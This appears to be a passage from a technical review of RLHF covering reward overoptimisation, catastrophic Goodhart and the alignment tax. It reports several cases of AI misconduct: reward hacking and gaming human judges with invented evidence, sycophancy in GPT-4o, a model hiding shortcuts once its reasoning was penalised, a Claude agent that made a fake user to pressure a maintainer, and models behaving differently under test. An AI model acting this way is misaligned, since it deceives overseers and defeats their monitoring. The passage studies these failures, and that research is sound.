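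With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the win rate peaked after the models had seen only a quarter of the comparisons. The RL formula fitted the win rates about twice as well as a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost at once. IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods, and showed little or none with the largest model. This supports the theoretical argument for IPO, which had previously rested on small bandit problems.

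DPO's training statistics did not reveal overoptimisation, because the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward were only weakly related to the quality of a model's summaries. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds overoptimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in methods that only select among samples, and concludes that optimising learned preferences causes it, whatever the method.

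### How many comparisons a given pressure needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy learns from $M$ comparisons and moves at most $K$ nats from the reference model. Then the average gain in true reward, $\Delta$, obeys

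$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar cost of raising an average. The second holds because a policy can only choose knowingly among the responses that appeared in the comparisons, and the best of a larger set is only slightly better.

With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1\%$, the second limit takes over at about 8.7 nats. Moving further adds risk and can't improve quality. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range to about 11 nats and raise the maximum gain from $4.2\sigma$ to $4.7\sigma$.

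Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that each proxy could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted far better than $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The team only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so they have not tested the rule on a policy that changes with training. They have not tested it on human labels either.

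### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how much probability a policy can move, but a reward model could make an error so large that moving very little probability onto the affected outputs raises the expected reward a lot. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and show that whether this can happen depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The probability of an error above $x$ falls at least as fast as some exponential in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

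Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference model, which is a heavy tail. For $t$ equal to a million, that probability is $10^{-18}$. A policy that produces such a response once in 10,000 attempts raises its average reward by at least 100. The divergence is only about

$$10^{-4}\times\ln\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}}\approx 0.003\text{ nats}$$

The other 9,999 responses are the same as before, so true quality hardly changes. A larger $t$ gives an even bigger reward with less divergence. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove it is possible for any heavy-tailed reward. A light tail rules it out. If the probability were $e^{-t}$, the same change would add about 1 nat of divergence for every unit of reward, however large $t$ was.

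If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty provably raises true quality without limit.

The reward models the team tested appear to be light-tailed. The team scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. On random strings of tokens, it was less clear whether Starling's scores were light-tailed, while those of a smaller reward model again looked normal. The team also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. They could not search every sequence, so some with more extreme scores may exist.

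The reassuring result therefore implies that the true reward should never fall, but it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. In their example, quality is normally distributed, mediocre responses get very noisy scores, and unusually good or bad ones get exact scores. The scores are right on average at every level of quality, but optimisation still achieves nothing because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses whose scores happen to be far too high.

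Training may not find such a policy even when one exists. But they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### When the judges are wrong

All these experiments treat the judgments of a larger reward model or GPT-4 as the truth. In practice, the reward model learns to copy the judgments of people, who make mistakes of their own, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

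Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program for a hard problem. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same kind of argument and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated what the judges did in a pilot study.

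Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could also run their own tests. None of the judges knew which version of the model had written each one, and the team paid them more for correct verdicts. The figures are percentages and compare judgements before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
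|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The judges' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges were less accurate than chance.

After RLHF, the model's wrong answers were harder to spot. Before, it sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other. Now its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. Its programs also became more tangled, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the program written before RLHF.

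When the team trained on true correctness instead, the models did get better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than PPO itself, caused the problem. The time limits matter, though, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes, and judges with an hour might have caught many of the errors. But developers' own raters are often in a hurry too.

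A model can also please a judge by agreeing with them. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in five AI assistants. They also examined Anthropic's comparison data as a possible source, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Wen and colleagues point out that Sharma and colleagues instructed the model to deceive the human judges, so that part of the study did not show that ordinary training leads to deception.

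In the best-known case in a product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more flattering. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

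OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results. This account is OpenAI's own, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the buttons contributed. But the trial could hardly have caught the fault, because it measured user approval, which the new reward had increased.

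### Remedies

**Stopping early** is the easiest remedy. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked as well as a KL penalty, and for some of the DPO models it would have meant using a quarter of the data. But to know when quality peaks, a developer needs a better measure of it than the reward model. New human judgements can provide one, as long as the policy hasn't learned to fool people too.

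**Fresh comparisons** let a developer retrain the reward model on what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to $k$ rounds of this:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the constants used earlier, four rounds would raise the true reward at 20 nats from 0.9 to about 2.1. Both figures are predictions. The formula assumes that each round brings as much improvement as a first round of the same length. This can't continue indefinitely, and the team expects the assumption to fail when rounds become very short. Repeating the rounds also doesn't reduce the share of each gain that is due to noise. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a version that needs fewer resources, which feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model so that the reward model can adapt during training.

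An **ensemble** scores each response with several reward models and counts a high score only if the models agree on it. Suppose three reward models give a flawed response 3.0, 2.8 and 0.5, and a good one 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. The flawed response has the higher average, but the good one ranks higher if each response is judged by its lowest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the general idea as penalising responses whose reward estimate is less trustworthy.

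Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using a large reward model as the ground truth, as in the 2022 experiment. With best-of-n, cautious scoring nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved the results by up to 70%. With PPO, it always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of their paper's title. Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to share errors, and taking the lowest of three scores does not protect against an error that all three share. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

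**Other constraints** can penalise a policy more than KL does for making rare responses common. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) proposes the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\sum_y \pi(y)^2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)-1$. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained 100 with a KL divergence of 0.003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about ten billion. In general, the gain in average reward can't exceed the standard deviation of the reference model's rewards multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. But constraining chi-squared divergence also holds back good responses that the reference model seldom writes. Raising the frequency of a correct proof from one attempt in a million to one in two gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

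One could also cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create another error. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a huge loss.

**Correcting a known fault**, such as a bias towards length, may not prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, which changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate. The models still overoptimised, perhaps even more than without the penalty, so length was evidently not the only thing they could exploit.

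None of these remedies helps when the judges are wrong, since protecting the reward model better only makes the policy match their judgments more closely. Detectors that read a network's internal activity haven't solved this either. The one Wen and colleagues tried was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but little better than chance on code from their own RLHF model.

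### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. They could also penalise the model whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning as well.

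The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

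In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The experiment was small and did not feed into any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The mentions had been useful because nothing rewarded the model for leaving them out.

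### Whether developers can keep up

Overoptimisation is arguably manageable. The curves are smooth and fairly predictable, and true quality rises for some distance before it falls. Larger reward models and more data push the peak further out. The reward models that researchers have measured don't appear to have errors large enough to make a KL penalty useless. OpenAI also noticed the fault in GPT-4o and began to withdraw the update within days.

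Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his reasoning that training gives models an incentive to get high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that models learn to game the grading as they become more capable.

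His example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When the project's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was acceptable. The agent was trying to influence a human judge directly, which goes well beyond writing a persuasive answer. But because this happened while the agent was carrying out a task, the example doesn't show that human feedback caused the behaviour.

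Gao and colleagues had set this possibility aside, saying that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward deliberately and that their curves might not hold for models that were. Christiano thinks evaluation is already affected. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports him as saying that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. If so, the measurements developers need in order to stop in time would become less reliable as models improve.

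In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano said that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent systems under control. The forecast of a takeover depends on much more than reward models, including how fast AI improves and how developers respond. No experiment described here tests that forecast.

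## What the model keeps and what it loses

After fine-tuning on human feedback, a model may lose some earlier abilities, its confidence may match its accuracy less closely, and its responses may vary less. Researchers often call all of these the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues use the term for any extra expense or other drawback of aligning a model, including lower benchmark scores. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, use it for forgetting, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for the loss of variety.

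These losses can occur separately, and each has its own measure. A model that once gave a correct answer in five different wordings and now always uses the same one has lost variety but no accuracy. A model that loses its ability to use French may remain as varied and well calibrated in English as before.

| Loss | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Abilities | Fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training data |
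| Calibration | Average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy |
| Variety | How many different meanings appear when the model answers one prompt many times |

### The alignment tax in 2022

RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks. They included SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, and translation from French to English. OpenAI worried that such losses would encourage people to use unaligned models. Its remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining updates into PPO, which adds a term to the objective:

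$$J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, as before, and the coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to predicting ordinary text relative to the reward. Mixing in this text reduced the drops in performance on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results.

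Mixing seems to have had a drawback of its own, since the mixed model gave fewer true and informative answers than plain PPO at every size in the TruthfulQA results given earlier. But SFT and reinforcement learning together took little computation, less than 2% of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

Anthropic found that the effect of fine-tuning from human feedback on benchmark accuracy depended on model size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that modest alignment methods did not harm large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. Small models lost a good deal of accuracy. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed about the same when it also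 contained worked examples. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was the only benchmark on which the large models did not improve.

A gain that disappears once the prompt includes examples suggests that RLHF made the models better at recognising what kind of answer was expected, not more knowledgeable. Anthropic offered a similar explanation when RLHF improved the programming of models it had already trained on code. It also warned that studies of small models could mislead people about large ones, which applies to most of the experiments on forgetting below. But Anthropic's seven benchmarks did not include translation, DROP or SQuAD, so its results don't show that large models keep all their abilities.

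### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated several responses per prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the one a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined too. The team compared each model with the version just before RLHF, so SFT can't explain these losses.

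They tried stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and restricting training to a small set of added parameters. All of these reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging each parameter's values before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.70 after, averaging with $\alpha=0.5$ sets it to 0.60. Averaging needs no further training. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replaying pretraining text during RLHF, even with up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data, which is probably why replaying it protected so little.

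Surprisingly, blending two networks works. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the early layers hold features that every task needs, such as representations of words, and averaging combines two slightly different sets of them. Consistent with this, averaging only the early layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The team then gave each third of the network its own $\alpha$ and tested the method on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The win rate barely changed on a second model. The method reduces the tax but, as the team acknowledges, does not eliminate it.

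### Losses that differ between tasks

An average over benchmarks can hide large differences. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on 549 preference pairs, most of them about company filings, using DPO combined with SFT on the preferred responses. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, then tested the models on three tasks that require an exact response format.

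| Task | Required response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The company, section and date of a filing | −0.55 |
| Tool calls | The name of a tool and its settings | −3.52 |
| Routing | One of five labels | −30 |

Yuan also checked whether the data could rule out a change of more than 5 points in either direction, and only extraction passed. This is a stricter test than finding no significant difference, which may only mean that the experiment was too small.

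Most of the preferred responses in training were about 200 words long, and none was a routing label. Yuan suspects that routing performance fell most because its answers were the least like the training data, though three tasks are too few to establish this. The preference pairs didn't include extraction either, but at least half of the extraction questions concerned a company and section that the pairs covered, which may have protected performance on that task. GPT-4o-mini wrote the degraded responses that the model learned to avoid, so the two responses in each pair were easier to tell apart than they would be in real human comparisons.

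Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 62%. The model had changed how it wrote section names, for example "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", and the scorer counted only exact matches. Once Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%. A benchmark can therefore record a change of style as a lost ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests putting a few worked examples in the prompt to check whether an ability is really lost. If it comes back, training had only suppressed it.

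*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the tax by choosing which of Anthropic's human comparisons to train on.

### RL's Razor

The studies above compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Since 2025, researchers have also asked whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT when both teach a new task equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that it does.

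A task usually has many equally good solutions. Some researchers claim that how much a model forgets depends on how far it moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. On-policy training tends to find a nearby solution, because it can only reinforce responses that the model already writes. SFT pulls the model towards its training examples, even when they are very different from the model's own responses.

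The three summaries of the email have starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If any summary that names the day counts as correct, summaries 2 and 3 are correct and summary 1 is not. A policy that drops summary 1 and keeps the other two in proportion writes them 75% and 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.92 nats. If every written example happens to be summary 3, SFT leads to a policy that always writes summary 3, with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. Both policies are always correct. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own responses for correctness always gives the nearest correct distribution, meaning the one with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. They also prove that policy gradient training converges to the nearest correct policy, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

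The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting old ones that each method could reach. For the language model, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As scores on the new tasks rose, the benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

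The best-known number from the paper, an $R^2$ of 0.96 between KL divergence and forgetting, comes from a toy network. The network learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, where any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, while changes in its weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

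The researchers could also test the theory directly in the toy network, because they could calculate which correct labels were closest to what it already predicted. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that distance from the network's original predictions matters more than the choice of algorithm, at least in a network this small.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses and learns from wrong ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

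| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the current policy | REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Responses from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

Whether the method used wrong answers made little difference. What mattered was who had written the responses.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, with other tasks and with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the gain on the training task, then the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. The SFT examples were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

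| Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but generally forgot about as little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain why its models forget so little. Models trained with SFT also forgot little when they generated new training responses before each pass through the data.

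A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU by SFT, using correct responses sampled once from the starting model, lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. It also ended up nearly ten times as far from its starting point. RL's Razor does not easily explain this result. By Shenfeld's proof, those responses come from the nearest correct distribution, so training on them should be close to ideal. Training evidently went past that distribution, perhaps because the model memorised the few responses it saw for each prompt. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned the task less well. Fresh samples seem to help both by giving the policy a nearby target and by correcting it as it moves.

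KL divergence was also a weaker guide to forgetting in these experiments. Its correlation with the losses was 0.52 across all models, tasks and methods, so it explained about 27% of the variation. On MMLU, for example, the small Llama diverged more after SFT on the larger model's responses than after SFT on its own, but lost fewer points. The correlation may be weaker partly because it pools tasks whose responses differ greatly in length, and longer responses allow larger divergences.

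On-policy training doesn't always find the nearest solution, even in a very simple case. In an experiment described earlier, GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for writing 1 or 2. The nearest solution was to change nothing, but almost every run settled on a single number.

Chen and colleagues also explain the flaw in the common intuition that reinforcement learning will abandon old abilities for the new task because it minimises the reverse KL, which people call mode-seeking. In their simulations with bell curves, the intuition held when the policy was a single curve that started on the old knowledge. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge had fallen by 0.70 with reverse KL and 0.64 with forward KL, which SFT minimises.

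They then gave the policy two curves, one on the old knowledge and one part of the way to the new task. Reverse KL moved the second curve and barely changed the first, while forward KL took probability from the old knowledge, reducing the overlap by 0.12. The two-curve version probably represents a language model better, because a language model can do many different things. But the policy also began to forget under reverse KL when the new task was far from anything it already did.

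### Two different comparisons

Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* trained any model on human preferences; every reward came from an automatic check of success. *Retaining by Doing* also tested some of its models on AlpacaEval, which uses chat prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate was 41.6% before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning on the three tasks. After SFT it was 23.5%, 11.6% and, for Countdown, 0%. These results show that reinforcement learning on other tasks can leave chat ability intact, but they don't show how training on human feedback affects other abilities.

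The early finding that RLHF has a tax is compatible with the later finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. OpenAI and Lin and colleagues compared a model after RLHF with an earlier version of it. The newer studies compare reinforcement learning with SFT when both produce similar gains. If a model loses 10 points with SFT and 3 with reinforcement learning for the same improvement, reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but still has a tax of 3 points.

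The studies also use different starting points. OpenAI measured InstructGPT's losses relative to GPT-3, so they include any damage from SFT. The models in the newer studies had already been instruction-trained and may have lost some abilities before the experiments began.

On-policy data doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Lin and colleagues trained a model on its own responses and still found substantial forgetting from the RLHF stage alone. A reward for general helpfulness may require more change than a reward for correct sums, because it can alter the style of almost every response. Testing this would require training two copies of the same model, one by RLHF and one by SFT, until people liked both equally, and then comparing what each had lost, which none of these studies did.

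### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual measure, expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

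Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and answers 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen letter. Confidence is harder to measure for open questions, because different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can express the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

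Pretraining should produce calibration even when no one trains for it explicitly. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, the model gives 70% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict in advance how likely it is to give each answer.

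A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pushes the model towards certainty. If a question has two possible answers and the likelier one is right 60% of the time, a model that gives that answer 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.54. The expected reward rises to 0.60 if the model always gives it. The KL penalty limits this push but does not remove it.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the usual historical evidence, for the finding that instruction training and RLHF can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. Since that report, Nakkiran and colleagues have run more than 650 tests on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer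 than a billion parameters. Models with further training were often overconfident.

One comparison tested the calibration of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the pretrained model, the model after SFT, and the model after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This suggests that preference training, rather than SFT, worsens calibration, though the comparison covered only one model family and did not include RLHF with a separate reward model.

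Pretrained models became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems in writing before answering. On grade-school problems, for example, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers differed from it. If a model that reasons before answering is poorly calibrated, human feedback is therefore not necessarily the cause.

Verifiable rewards can also harm calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics before training with these rewards, and greater overconfidence afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same data by SFT, GRPO and DPO. GRPO raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap with confidence, but the model became no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. SFT restored good calibration to a model whose training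 had ended with reinforcement learning.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also repairs calibration by further fine-tuning. Up to a point, this does not reduce performance, but models that developers have fine-tuned further to improve performance need an explicit penalty on calibration error.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to how instruction-trained models judge their own answers. They are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, so changing how one asks is another way to reduce some of the overconfidence, and it needs no training.

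### Variety

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits Kirk and colleagues (2024), among others, with showing that alignment concentrates probability on a narrow set of preferred responses, so responses vary less in meaning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and the preference stage, DPO, reduced it. After alignment, the model's repeated answers all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

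Writing with a model's help can also make people's work less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites one experiment in which AI assistance improved individual stories but made them more alike, and another in which writing with InstructGPT made people's essays less varied in content.

Maximising a reward can increase variety as well as reduce it. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes diversity as roughly the average rarity of a group's members. If we take a response's rarity to be $-\ln\pi(y)$, this average is the entropy of the policy. For the three summaries, the entropy starts at 0.90 nats. Under the optimal policy from earlier, it rises to 1.09 at $\beta=1$ because the reward favours the rarest summary, then falls to 0.82 at $\beta=0.5$ and almost to zero at $\beta=0.1$.

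Human raters may push the other way from the start. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators tend to favour responses that a pretrained model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This liking for familiar text is called typicality bias. To see how much it could matter, suppose that the three summaries are equally good but raters add a small bonus for familiarity, $a\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

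$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

With $a=0.1$, raters would choose summary 1 over summary 3 in only about 54% of comparisons, a bias that few developers would notice. Yet at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy writes summary 1 in 78% of cases, up from 60%. At $\beta=0.02$, within the range that worked best for InstructGPT, the share rises above 98%. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because the reward model would already match the raters' preferences.

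Sameness can also come from sources other than preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on an open model that kept writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias. They traced this to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that SFT can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the dataset.

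Remedies can change either the prompt or the training. Verbalized Sampling, described in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, prompts the model for several responses and their probabilities. DivPO trains the model to prefer good responses that are rare.

### When one answer is enough

Narrower output is sometimes an improvement. In Yuan's routing task, each request has one correct label, so any variation is an error. Someone who asks a chatbot for the date of a meeting wants the same date every time. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* argues that a measure of diversity should reflect what matters to the people concerned rather than a universal standard. By that test, losing variety matters a good deal for stories, lists of ideas and questions on which people reasonably disagree.

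A lack of variety is still a problem because, as Korbak and colleagues pointed out, the spread of a model's responses shows how uncertain it is. Under Nakkiran's measure, a model whose 50 responses to a question all mean the same thing counts as 100% confident. If this happens on half of the TruthfulQA questions, the model is well calibrated on that half only if nearly all of those answers are true.
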